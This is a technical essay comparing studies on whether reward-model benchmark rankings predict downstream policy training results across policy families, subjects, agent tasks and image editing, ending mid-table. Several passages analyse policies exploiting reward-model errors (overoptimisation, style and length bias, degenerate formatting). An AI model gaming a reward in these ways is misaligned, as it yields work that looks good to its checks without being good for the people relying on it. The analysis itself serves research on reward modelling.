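A leaderboard ranks reward models the same way for every developer, whichever policy they plan to train. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proved that which of two reward models is better can depend on the initial policy, but the proof does not show how often this happens. The most direct evidence that a mismatch matters comes from a PPO experiment that Malik and colleagues ran alongside their best-of-16 test.

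### Seventeen reward models and one policy

Malik and colleagues used 17 of their own reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, the policy from their best-of-16 test, on prompts from the Tulu 3 preference data. The learning rate fell linearly from $3 \times 10^{-7}$, and the KL penalty coefficient was 0.05. They tested each policy on nine tasks and reported the best checkpoint across several settings. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1. A version trained with DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3.

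The reward models differed in their base model and in their preference data, which was the Tulu set (270,000 pairs), the Skywork set (80,000 pairs from existing datasets) or both. These are 12 of the 17:

| Base of the reward model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B RL | Both | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Both | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
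| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 59.1 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Both | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Both | 71.9 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
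| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

(The last two columns average different sets of tasks, so they are not comparable with each other.)

Nine of the reward models had the same base model and prompts as the policy and were trained on correctly labelled preferences. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, so the benchmark would have been little help to a developer choosing among the nine.

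The five mismatched reward models trained clearly worse policies, with scores from 54.5 to 58.5. The reward model that scored highest on the benchmark barely improved the policy. Picking it would have given a developer a selection regret of 6.2 points, compared with 0.9 for picking the highest scorer among the matched nine. Without the three reward models with reversed preferences, the Pearson correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is −0.72.

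Malik and colleagues repeated the mismatched runs with a weaker KL penalty, and the gap remained. Other benchmarks would not have helped either, because RewardBench, RM-Bench and the checkable part of PPE all rank the three Llama-based reward models above the other 14.

### Base model and prompts

The experiment contains two kinds of mismatch, and some of the runs allow a comparison of their effects. These reward models all trained for one epoch at the same learning rate. The table gives the score of each resulting policy:

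| Preference data | Built on Tulu 3 8B SFT | Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 59.5, 60.3 | 56.4 |
| Both | 60.4 | 54.5, 55.8 |
| Skywork | 58.5 | not tested |

Changing only the base model cost about 3.5 points with the Tulu data and about 5 with both sets. Leaving out the Tulu data cost 1 to 2 points. Where the table shows two scores in a cell, they differ by 0.8 and 1.3 points, which gives a rough idea of the noise. The effect of the base model is well outside it, but the effect of the prompts is not, at least in this comparison. (The other Skywork-only reward model, which trained for two epochs, did worse, at 57.0.)

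The second mismatch, labelled "prompts", also involves responses. The Tulu data include responses that Tulu 3 SFT wrote, so the reward models trained only on Skywork data were not trained on the policy's prompts or its responses.

The two mismatches gave different results in best-of-16. The three Llama-based reward models did better than all the others when selecting from responses by the same Tulu policy that they later failed to train. They were evidently good at judging what the policy wrote at the start, so training must have failed because of how it used their scores or what the policy wrote later. The two Skywork-only reward models were mediocre at best-of-16 too, and only one of the nine matched reward models did worse than they did.

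The lineages tested were also fairly closely related. Malik and colleagues tested only reward models with the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) as the policy, because mixing tokenizers is harder to implement. That ruled out Qwen, for example. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT both started from the pretrained model Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their later training. A reward model from an entirely separate family could have a larger or smaller effect.

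A bigger gap in the evidence is that the experiment used only one policy. The Llama-based reward models may have failed because they did not match Tulu, or they may train any policy poorly. Telling these apart would require training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with the same reward models and checking whether the Llama-based ones produced better results. Without that run, we don't know whether the ranking, which was wrong for Tulu, would have been right for Llama.

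### The same reward models on four policies

In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) used seven reward models to train four policies with PPO, then tested the trained policies on 20 benchmarks. Two of the reward models were their own POLAR models, which score a response by comparing it with a reference answer. The other five were conventional.

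| Reward model | InternLM3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 56.49 | 47.36 | 54.95 | 64.49 |
| InternLM2-Reward-7B | 57.82 | 48.06 | 54.95 | 64.29 |
| Skywork-Reward-8B | 57.92 | 49.22 | 57.04 | 66.08 |
| InternLM2-Reward-20B | 58.09 | 47.70 | 56.15 | 65.25 |
| Skywork-Reward-27B | 58.34 | 49.44 | 57.84 | 66.64 |
| WorldPM-72B-UltraFeedback | 60.49 | 49.64 | 58.83 | 67.15 |
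| POLAR-1.8B | 62.60 | 52.71 | 60.35 | 68.55 |
| POLAR-7B | 63.18 | 56.33 | 60.90 | 70.47 |

The reward models rank in a similar order for all four policies. The Spearman correlation between the rankings for any two policies is at least 0.89, and the top four reward models are in the same order for every policy. A developer who chose the best reward model for one of these policies could therefore have used it for the other three with no regret.

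Part of this agreement comes from the POLAR models, which were trained with reference answers that the conventional reward models did not have. Their large lead raises the correlation, as deliberately bad reward models did in earlier experiments. Among the five conventional reward models, the correlations range from 0.70 between InternLM3 and Llama to 1.00 between the two sizes of Qwen. Five reward models are too few for a precise estimate, but these correlations are still far from the reversal that Malik and colleagues saw.

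Some results suggest that reward models work better with policies from their own model family. The two InternLM reward models raised the InternLM policy's average by about 1.5 points and the other policies' by about 0.5. The two Skywork models did slightly better on the other policies than on InternLM's. But Skywork-Reward-8B, which was built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, improved that model by 1.9 points and Qwen2.5-7B by 2.1. This counts against a simple rule that reward models work best on their own base model, though with one result per combination, differences this small could be due to chance.

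A developer who cares about one skill should expect the ranking to be less stable across policies than it is for the average over 20 benchmarks. On coding, InternLM2-Reward-7B was the best of the five conventional reward models for the InternLM3 policy, raising its score by 4.2 points, but it lowered Llama's score by 11.5 points. The Spearman correlation between the five models' coding rankings was 0.40 for InternLM3 and Llama, and −0.30 for InternLM3 and either Qwen policy.

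Dou and colleagues also found that POLAR-1.8B and POLAR-7B predicted human preferences about equally well. When the two were used to train policies, POLAR-7B led by 0.6 points with InternLM3 and Qwen2.5-7B but by 3.6 points with Llama. Reward models that tie on a benchmark may therefore produce similar results with one policy and quite different results with another.

Other experiments with several policies give less consistent results. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, the reward model that trained the best OLMo policy made a Llama policy worse.

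### Why gains in a new family are not enough

Researchers often show that their reward model also improves a policy from a second family. This is good evidence that the reward model generalises, but several reward models could improve both policies and still rank differently for each.

More formally, write the gain that reward model $r$ brings to family $f$ as

$$G_{rf} = m_f + a_r + b_{rf} + e_{rf}.$$

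Here $m_f$ is the average gain in that family, $a_r$ is how useful the reward model is in general, $b_{rf}$ is how well it suits that particular family, and $e_{rf}$ is noise. If the parts are independent and equally variable in each family, the expected correlation between two families is about

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(a)}{\mathrm{Var}(a) + \mathrm{Var}(b) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}.$$

The correlation does not depend on the average gain $m_f$, so even very large gains in every family do not determine it. For the five conventional reward models in the POLAR experiment, the correlation estimated from the published averages is about 0.78. With only one result per combination, we cannot tell how much of the shortfall from 1 is real mismatch and how much is noise.

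*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) comes a little closer to testing a ranking. Shi, Huang and colleagues alternately updated a Llama policy and a Llama-based reward model. To update the reward model, they treated the new policy's responses as better than the old policy's, filtering out doubtful pairs. They then used three versions of the reward model to train a policy from another family, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, with one round of DPO.

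| Reward model | RewardBench | Mistral's win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.7 | 42.8% | 42.0% |
| After one update | 85.8 | 45.0% | 45.5% |
| After two updates | 87.0 | 51.0% | 46.8% |

RewardBench ranked the three reward models in the right order for Mistral. But a random order would be right one time in six, and these three are versions of the same model, so they are much more alike than the candidates on a leaderboard. The last update raised the plain win rate by 6 points but the length-adjusted win rate by only 1.3, so much of the gain may have come from longer responses.

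In *HumblePRM*, Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026) built two reward models for answering questions about images, both on Qwen 3.5 0.8B and with the same data. One scores only the final response. The other, a process reward model, scores each step separately: the description of the image, the judgement of whether the evidence is sufficient, and the response. The researchers used both to train Qwen 3.5 2B with GRPO, then repeated the procedure with Gemma 4 E4B, which has a different tokenizer and pretraining history.

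| Reward model | Qwen, clear images | Gemma, clear images | Qwen, ambiguous images | Gemma, ambiguous images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 47.4% | 60.1% | 48.7% | 59.0% |
| Final response only | 54.7% | 62.6% | 48.3% | 55.4% |
| Each step | 54.1% | 63.2% | 61.6% | 63.6% |

On ambiguous images, where the policy should decline to answer and explain what is unclear, the process reward model trained the better policy in both families. Its advantage was 13 points with Qwen and 8 with Gemma. On clear images the order flipped, but both differences were only 0.6 points, well within the noise for 1,200 questions. Reddy and colleagues did not repeat the training with other random seeds.

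The result does show that a reward model can successfully train a policy from a different lineage, in this case a Qwen reward model and a Gemma policy. But two reward models would keep the same order half the time by chance, so a convincing test of rankings would need more of them, perhaps a dozen from several lineages. Each would need to be used to train policies from several families more than once.

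### Why the policy family might matter

The policy family determines what the responses look like, and reward models have long seemed sensitive to that. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested a small reward model on summaries. Its accuracy was 72.3% on the original English text, 70.3% when they translated only the prompts into French, Spanish or German, and 65.7% when they translated only the responses. The model also became more overconfident with translated responses, but not with translated prompts.

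A new policy family changes the responses but can leave the prompts the same, so it is the more harmful kind of shift. However, translation is a much cruder change than a switch from Llama to Qwen. The experiment also used only one reward model, so it tests how well a reward model generalises but provides no evidence about rankings.

#### Style and length

Reward models tend to favor certain features regardless of content. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested this with pairs in which one response had more of a given feature, and reports that the models preferred the more structured response in 89.5% of cases and the wordier one in 60.1%. Policy families differ in how they use lists, headings and length, so the same bias could distort scores more for one family than for another.

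Malik and colleagues found that reward models favor responses from their own base model, even when the reward models are all trained on the same data. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) identifies response style and post-training data as two influences on self-preference in language models that act as judges.

A constant bonus for one family's responses would do no harm in training, because all the responses to a prompt come from the same policy and the baseline removes the bonus. The bonus becomes a problem if the policy can learn the favoured style. A Llama-based reward model might reward a Tulu policy for sounding more like Llama. A Tulu-based reward model might favour Tulu's style just as strongly, but the policy already writes that way, so it has less to exploit.

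This could explain why the Llama-based reward models did well at best-of-16 but badly in PPO, since only PPO can turn a rare writing habit into the policy's usual style. Testing this guess would require comparing the style of the trained policies.

#### Shared representations

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, worked out how training a conventional reward model on one pair changes its score for an unseen response $y$. If $h$, the list of numbers that makes up the base model's last internal state, stays fixed, the change is

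$$\Delta r(y) = c\,\big\langle h_y,\; h_{y^+} - h_{y^-} \big\rangle,$$

where $y^+$ is the chosen response, $y^-$ the rejected one, and $c$ a positive number that depends on the learning rate and the current scores. The score rises if the base model represents $y$ as more like the chosen response than the rejected one.

Two base models could both represent the chosen response as $(1, 0)$ and the rejected one as $(0, 1)$, but represent another response $y$ differently, the first as $(0.9, 0.2)$ and the second as $(0.3, 0.6)$. Training on the same pair would then raise the first reward model's score for $y$ by $0.7c$ and lower the second's by $0.3c$. If one policy family often produces responses like $y$ and another never does, this difference matters only for the first family.

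Reward models built on different language models can favour different answers. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma. They had each model score every possible token as a response to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word. One Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while a Llama-based model from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, favoured "Freedom". Across the ten models, those based on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about achievement, and those based on Gemma to words about relationships. The underlying language models showed the same split in the probabilities they gave these words, even before instruction training.

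This explains why the same preference data can produce different reward models, but not why a match with the policy should help. It also cannot fully explain the PPO results with Tulu. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT share their pretraining, so the difference between them must come from later training.

Razin and colleagues also studied a type of reward model that is more sensitive to wording. An implicit reward model has no separate scoring layer. Its score for a response depends on how much more probable the response has become since training began:

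$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the language model after training on preferences, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same model before that training, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. Raising the probability of one wording can lower that of another with the same meaning, because only one of them can fill a given place in the sentence. In a simple experiment, the chosen responses agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. Conventional and implicit reward models both reached 100% accuracy on the original wording. On paraphrases, the conventional models stayed at 100%, but the implicit ones fell to about 2%.

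Two reward models can therefore tie on one family's phrasing and be worlds apart on another's. The effect was smaller with realistic data. On UltraFeedback responses that had been paraphrased or translated, conventional reward models were right 66.5% of the time and implicit ones 60.2%. Before the rewording, they had scored 75.2% and 64.6%. The conventional type lost more accuracy but stayed ahead, so in this case the ranking held better than the reward models did. (On maths and code, the implicit type was ahead.)

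#### Reward variance

Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so the Llama-based reward models may have scored Tulu's responses too close together for PPO to make much progress. This explanation also fits their best-of-N results, because low variance does not affect best-of-N.

Low variance and exploitation of the reward model might each leave the best checkpoint scoring little more than the untrained policy, so the published PPO scores cannot distinguish between them. The reward model's own score during training would help. If it barely rose, low variance would be a likely cause, and if it rose steeply while the policy's test results did not, the policy was probably exploiting the reward model's errors.

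### Copying the recipe

Malik and colleagues advise developers to "take the recipe" of a top reward model instead of using the finished model. Developers would use the same preference data and training settings to train a reward model from a base model in the policy's own lineage.

In their results, two Llama-based reward models trained on both preference sets, for one epoch at the same learning rate, scored 71.9 and 72.9 on the benchmark. A reward model trained the same way from Tulu 3 8B SFT scored only 67.9, but the policy trained with it reached 60.4, compared with 55.8 and 54.5 for the policies trained with the Llama-based models. A developer who follows the advice should therefore be prepared to accept a lower benchmark score.

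Benchmark rankings of recipes seem fairly stable across base models. Malik and colleagues tried Skywork preference data, Tulu preference data, and both together on five base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. On all five, the combined data scored highest on average, followed by Skywork alone and then Tulu alone. Yet for the Tulu policy, PPO worked better with the Tulu data than with Skywork. A recipe that ranks higher on every base model can still be the wrong choice if its data do not suit the policy's prompts and responses.

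A method for learning rewards may also work less evenly in a new policy family. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) repeated a method that learns rewards from example responses, this time with Gemma 3-4B. Starting from a fine-tuned version of the policy, the method raised the win rate against the original Gemma model from 50.1% to 61.8%. The improvement was mostly in responses meant for children, with none in those for adults. The method made little difference when it started from the original model.

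Training a reward model takes modest compute if the recipe works the first time. An 8-billion-parameter model took Malik and colleagues 64 GPU-hours per epoch, about 8% of the 768 GPU-hours for one PPO run. Searching for good settings by trying three learning rates with one, two and three epochs each would take 1,152 GPU-hours. Training a single 70-billion-parameter reward model took 1,280 GPU-hours.

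The developer also needs the preference data, and may have to collect new labels if the data do not cover the policy's prompts. Three of the ten highest-scoring reward models that Malik and colleagues list are commercial models from Google and Anthropic. Outside developers can use these as judges but can't rebuild them on another base model, because they have no recipe to copy.

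## Whether a ranking holds in another domain

A new domain changes both the prompts and the responses, and often what makes a response good. Domains can differ in subject matter (everyday chat or counselling), task structure (a single answer or a long programming session) and modality (text or images).

As with policy families, the fact that a reward model improves a policy in a new domain is not evidence that a ranking of reward models holds there. To test the ranking, researchers would need to compare several reward models on the same task.

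### Subject matter

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares sources of reward for instruction following by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO on WildChat prompts, once with each source. The policy generated two responses to each prompt, the reward source scored both, and training used the 40% of pairs whose scores differed most.

Two of the sources were conventional reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and ArmoRM, which ranked 4th and 24th on RewardBench in July 2025. A third was a checklist of yes-or-no requirements that a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, wrote for each prompt. The same model rated how well each response met the requirements, with help from a program when code could check them. The checklists scored lower overall on RewardBench than either reward model, mainly because they scored low on safety.

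| Test | Untrained policy | Skywork | ArmoRM | Checklists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, strict marking | 72.5 | 68.0 | 70.2 | 72.6 |
| FollowBench, all constraints met | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 75.3 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 84.1 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 44.8 | 37.6 | 36.2 |

The first three tests check whether a response meets detailed constraints, and all three exactly reverse RewardBench's order. AlpacaEval, which tests general helpfulness, gives the same order as RewardBench, perhaps partly because the two share some prompts. A developer who chose Skywork for its RewardBench score would have ended up with a policy worse than the untrained one on IFEval and FollowBench, with selection regrets of 4.6 and 5.8 points respectively.

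Three candidates fall into exactly reverse order by chance one time in six, and the three constraint tests measure such similar skills that their results are hardly independent. Each reward source had only one training run. On IFEval, the order depends on the scoring scheme. Under a looser one, which cleans up responses slightly before checking them, Skywork beat ArmoRM and raised the policy's score slightly, from 75.0 to 75.8.

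Instruction following also covers more than one domain. On FollowBench, training with Skywork raised the policy's score on format constraints from 60.0% to 62.7% but lowered its score on content constraints, which narrow down what an answer should cover, from 60.0% to 52.8%.

#### Counselling

*PRMB* (Zhou, Chen et al., 2026) directly compares a general benchmark with a specialised one. The specialised benchmark, also called PRMB, covers cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured form of talking therapy. It has 13,893 prompts from 118 real or simulated cases of six sessions each, and every prompt includes a summary of what the client has said so far. The chosen response is the counsellor's reply from the case. The rejected responses come from language models instructed to make a subtle mistake, such as judging the client or not listening. Three licensed therapists agreed with 86%, 92% and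 94% of the labels on a sample of 200 pairs.

To test the benchmark's predictions, the researchers sampled 16 responses per prompt from each of four policies and had each reward model pick one. They measured how closely the selected responses resembled the counsellor's reply using BERTScore, which matches words in two texts by their meaning in context. PRMB's Spearman correlation with these results was 0.700, and RewardBench 2's was 0.633.

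Zhou and colleagues conclude that PRMB is the more reliable predictor, but the difference is far too small to support this. The p-values they report fit nine reward models, the number of conventional ones on their leaderboard. With nine, the Spearman correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{9(9^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{\sum d^2}{120},$$

where $d$ is the difference between a reward model's two ranks. The sum of squares is therefore 36 for PRMB and 44 for RewardBench 2. Swapping two neighbours in a benchmark's ranking is enough to change the sum by 8, if the two are four places apart in the best-of-16 results. The interval around a correlation from nine reward models is also very wide, as in the PPE experiment.

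BERTScore also favours PRMB. The counsellor's reply is always the right answer in PRMB, and BERTScore rewards resemblance to that same kind of reply, so a reward model that simply gives high scores to replies that sound like a counsellor's does well on both PRMB and the downstream test. RewardBench 2 has no such advantage. Resemblance is also a poor measure of good therapy, since two equally helpful replies can use quite different words, and a reply that blames the client may differ from a kind one by a single "not". Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that BERTScore captures surface similarity and not whether a reply is therapeutically appropriate. It would be fairer to have therapists compare the selected responses.

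The result for RewardBench 2 is arguably more interesting, since its ranking seems to carry over to counselling to some extent even though the benchmark doesn't focus on it. On PRMB, the four Skywork-Reward-V2 models built on Qwen3 ranked in order of size, from 8 billion parameters at the top to 0.6 billion at the bottom. Surprisingly, the 8-billion-parameter model from the same series built on Llama 3.1 scored 59.3%, below even the smallest Qwen3 model, which scored 62.1%.

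#### Science and medicine

A benchmark in the right domain can still rank reward models badly. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that decide whether a scientific answer meets each criterion in a rubric. Most of these judges were probes, which are small classifiers that read the internal state of a frozen Qwen3 language model and predict whether GPT-4o would mark the criterion as met. The alternative was to ask Qwen3 for a written verdict.

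The researchers measured each judge's agreement with GPT-4o on a fixed set of answers, using macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives met and unmet criteria equal weight. They then trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO using five of the judges, changing only the judge between runs. GPT-4o graded the resulting policies on 100 new questions. The untrained policy scored 0.232.

| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4o | Trained policy's score | 95% interval |
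|---|---|---|---|
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 | 0.43 to 0.58 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 | 0.51 to 0.66 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 | 0.57 to 0.71 |
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 | 0.49 to 0.63 |
| 8B written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 | 0.52 to 0.66 |

Training with the most accurate judge produced the worst of the five policies, and training with the least accurate produced the second best. The Spearman correlation between the two columns is −0.50. Choosing the judge by accuracy would have given a policy that scored 0.137 below the best one, a loss of about a third of the improvement from the best judge. Five judges with one training run each are too few to show that accuracy is generally a poor way to choose a judge, and the intervals overlap widely, except between the 1.7B and 8B probes. Still, Zhang and colleagues' experiments on medical and scientific rubrics showed a similar mismatch.

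Xie and colleagues suspect that the 8B probe's scores were too close together. At step 800 they looked at eight groups of four responses per judge. The 8B probe scored every response above 0.95, and its scores had an average standard deviation of 0.0005 within a group, compared with 0.032 for the 1.7B probe. GRPO divides by that standard deviation, so with the 8B probe it was probably magnifying noise.

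However, the comparison ended at step 800, and by then the policy may have learned to write answers that the 8B probe overrates. In that case, the identical scores are a result of overoptimisation and not its cause. One answer from this policy consisted partly of repeated stray formatting, and GPT-4o gave it zero. Scores from the start of training would help to distinguish the two explanations. The mismatch may also have arisen because the 1.7B probe used in training learned from 500 labelled responses, while the one in the benchmark learned from 2,400.

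The same study measured transfer between subjects. The researchers fitted one 1.7B probe on science rubrics and another on medical rubrics, then tested each probe on both sets. The table shows the probes' agreement with GPT-4o on single criteria and the Pearson correlation between their overall scores and GPT-4o's.

| Probe fitted on | Criteria, science | Criteria, medicine | Overall score, science | Overall score, medicine |
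|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.754 | 0.718 | 0.720 | 0.789 |
| Medicine | 0.702 | 0.782 | 0.580 | 0.620 |

Both probes generalise fairly well, but their ranking on single criteria does not, because each probe beats the other in its own subject. The science probe has better overall scores in both subjects, so that ranking holds. Overall scores are the more relevant comparison here because a policy would train on them, but nobody used these two probes to train a medical policy.

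The researchers also ran 12 judges (four sizes of Qwen3, each used in three ways) on both the science set and a set of general prompts. The Spearman correlation between the two sets of results is 0.89, which is high, but the group includes some very weak judges that would come last on any test, and these raise the correlation. The order of the stronger judges was less stable. On general prompts, written verdicts from the 8B model were slightly ahead of the 1.7B probe, with 88.8% of the weighted criteria right against 87.5%. On science they were far behind, at 0.609 against 0.835. The probes had an advantage because the researchers fitted them separately on each set, while the 8B model received no training on either.

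### Task structure

A software agent fixes a bug by reading files, running commands and editing code, often over dozens of steps. The reward model has to score the whole record, called a trajectory, and some candidates have context windows too short to hold it, a limit that a benchmark of short answers would not reveal. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 12.5% of its trajectories fitted into 32,000 tokens, while 99.5% fitted into 128,000.

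Shum and colleagues trained reward models to predict, with a score from 0 to 1, whether a trajectory resolves the bug. Using two early versions, A and B, to pick the best of several attempts improved the success rate by similar amounts, 4.7 and 4.5 points. But when they were used as rewards for reinforcement learning, the policy trained with A improved steadily, while the one trained with B became unstable and collapsed.

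#### AUC and calibration error

Picking the best attempt depends only on which one scores highest, so the researchers added two measures that also take the other attempts' scores into account. The first is AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which PPE also uses. Here it is the chance that a successful trajectory scores above a failed one.

Suppose two of four attempts at a problem succeed. One reward model gives the successes 0.9 and 0.7 and the failures 0.3 and 0.2. Another gives the successes 0.9 and 0.1 and the failures 0.8 and 0.6. Choosing the highest-scored attempt yields a success with either model, but the first orders all four success–failure pairs correctly (an AUC of 1) and the second only two (an AUC of 0.5). Training with the second model would reward both failures more than the success scored 0.1.

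Expected calibration error (ECE) measures whether a score can be read as a probability. It sorts the trajectories into ten bins by score and compares each bin's average score with its actual success rate:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\,s_m - c_m\big|,$$

where bin $m$ holds $n_m$ of the $n$ trajectories, $s_m$ is their average score and $c_m$ is the share that succeeded. If half of the trajectories average 0.95 but only 60% of them succeed, and the other half average 0.25 and 25% succeed, the ECE is $0.5 \times 0.35 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.175$.

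A's AUC was 0.095 higher than B's, and its calibration error was about a third of B's. Shum and colleagues conclude that both measures matter for reinforcement learning. Their argument for AUC is convincing, because each wrongly ordered pair pushes the policy in the wrong direction. Their argument for calibration is weaker, because their derivation uses the raw score as the reward, whereas their experiments used GSPO, which, like GRPO, subtracts the average score of the attempts at each problem and divides by the standard deviation. If a perfectly calibrated reward model's scores all rose by 0.2, its ECE would go from 0 to 0.2, but the advantages would not change. Miscalibration affects this kind of training only when it differs between attempts at the same problem.

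Both measures also pool attempts at different problems, which can hide a serious weakness. Suppose the policy solves an easy problem 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time, and a reward model gives every attempt at the easy problem 0.9 and every attempt at the hard one 0.1. Its ECE is 0 and its AUC is 0.90 if ties count as half, but it is useless for training because all attempts at the same problem get the same score. A developer should therefore calculate AUC separately for each problem and average the results.

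The experiment with A and B can't show which property mattered, because the two also differed in the mix of successes and failures they were trained on, in which policies generated the trajectories and in where the problems came from. A reward model with a higher AUC is also not always better at picking the best attempt. On trajectories from Qwen3-Coder-Flash, the older reward model SWE-Gym had a higher AUC than DeepSWE (0.776 against 0.758), but the attempts it picked succeeded less often (51.2% against 53.2%).

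#### Training software agents

The finished reward model, SWE-RM, was trained on about 100,000 trajectories. Using it to choose among 32 attempts raised the success rate of Qwen3-Coder-Flash on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, from 51.6% to 62.0%, and that of the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 74.6%.

Shum and colleagues also trained a smaller Qwen3 policy with four different rewards: software tests alone, SWE-RM alone, both together, and a poorly calibrated reward model that was about as good at picking attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, the policy trained with both solved 54.8% of the problems, against 51.8% with tests alone. That is a difference of 15 problems from a single run each, so it could be partly luck. The other benchmarks support it:

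| Reward | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests alone | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated reward model | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The order is the same in every column except the one for multilingual problems, where the gap is 0.3 points. Within software work, then, the ranking of rewards on one set of problems predicted their ranking on the others well. But all four benchmarks involve similar skills, and the poorly calibrated reward model was so far behind that it would have come last on almost any test.

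#### Predicting an agent's success

*Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) examines how well a reward model for trajectories transfers. The model, Precog-RM, converts each agent action and each environment response into a vector, then combines these into a single vector for the trajectory. It scores a new trajectory by checking whether its vector is closer to the average for a few successful attempts at the same task or to the average for a few failed ones. It therefore needs some labelled attempts at every new task.

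The researchers used three policies and three benchmarks, which covered customer service, function calling and clinical diagnosis. More varied training data helped Precog-RM evaluate policies that were not in that data. Its average AUC on those policies was 0.795 after training on one policy's trajectories and 0.835 after training on two policies' trajectories.

This is evidence that a reward model can generalise, but not that a ranking of reward models does. The ranking of the three single-policy versions changes from policy to policy, because each is best on the policy it was trained on. None does badly on the other policies, and the lowest AUC is 0.763.

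Scores varied more across the benchmarks than the ranking of methods did. With a separate version trained for each benchmark, Precog-RM averaged 0.94 on customer service, 0.89 on function calling and 0.81 on clinical diagnosis, but it beat the simpler methods in seven of nine combinations of benchmark and policy. This suggests that the method is a good choice across these domains, though it doesn't show whether a trained model would keep its lead in a domain it wasn't trained on.

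### Modality

A text benchmark can rank reward models for images only if the models accept both text and images. Developers working on image editing need an image benchmark, and as with any other benchmark, they have to test whether its scores predict policy performance.

*EditScore* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced EditReward-Bench, a benchmark for reward models in image editing. Eleven editing models carried out instructions such as removing an object or changing the background. Two experts discussed five results for each instruction and agreed on a ranking. These rankings gave 3,072 pairs. The researchers then trained the same image editor, OmniGen2, with different reward models and graded it on GEdit-Bench, a test of editing quality.

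| Reward model | Accuracy on EditReward-Bench | OmniGen2's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 43.2% | 6.22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 62.1% | 6.42 |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.5% | 6.73 |
| EditScore-7B, average of four ratings | 72.7% | 6.68 |

Without training, OmniGen2 scored 6.28. The benchmark ranks the four reward models almost correctly, and the selection regret is only 0.05. But the comparison was easy, because the weakest reward model was below chance and made the editor slightly worse. (The low accuracy probably comes partly from counting a judge as wrong when it gives two images the same rating. Averaging four ratings breaks many of these ties, which may be why it raised EditScore-7B's accuracy from 65.9% to 72.7%.) EditReward-Bench also draws on GEdit-Bench for its editing tasks, so the two are not fully independent.

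*Joint Reward Modeling* (Yang, Long and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test with four reward models that share an architecture and the same 200,000 preference examples, and differ only in the text that went with the examples. One model was trained on preferences alone. Another was also trained to write captions. The full version, JRM, was trained to write explanations of why an edit was good or bad, and a control was trained on the same explanations shuffled among the wrong images. Each model then supplied the reward for training OmniGen2.

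| Reward model | Accuracy on EditReward-Bench | Gain on GEdit-Bench | Gain on ImgEdit-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled explanations | 68.3% | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Preferences alone | 79.2% | 0.82 | 0.23 |
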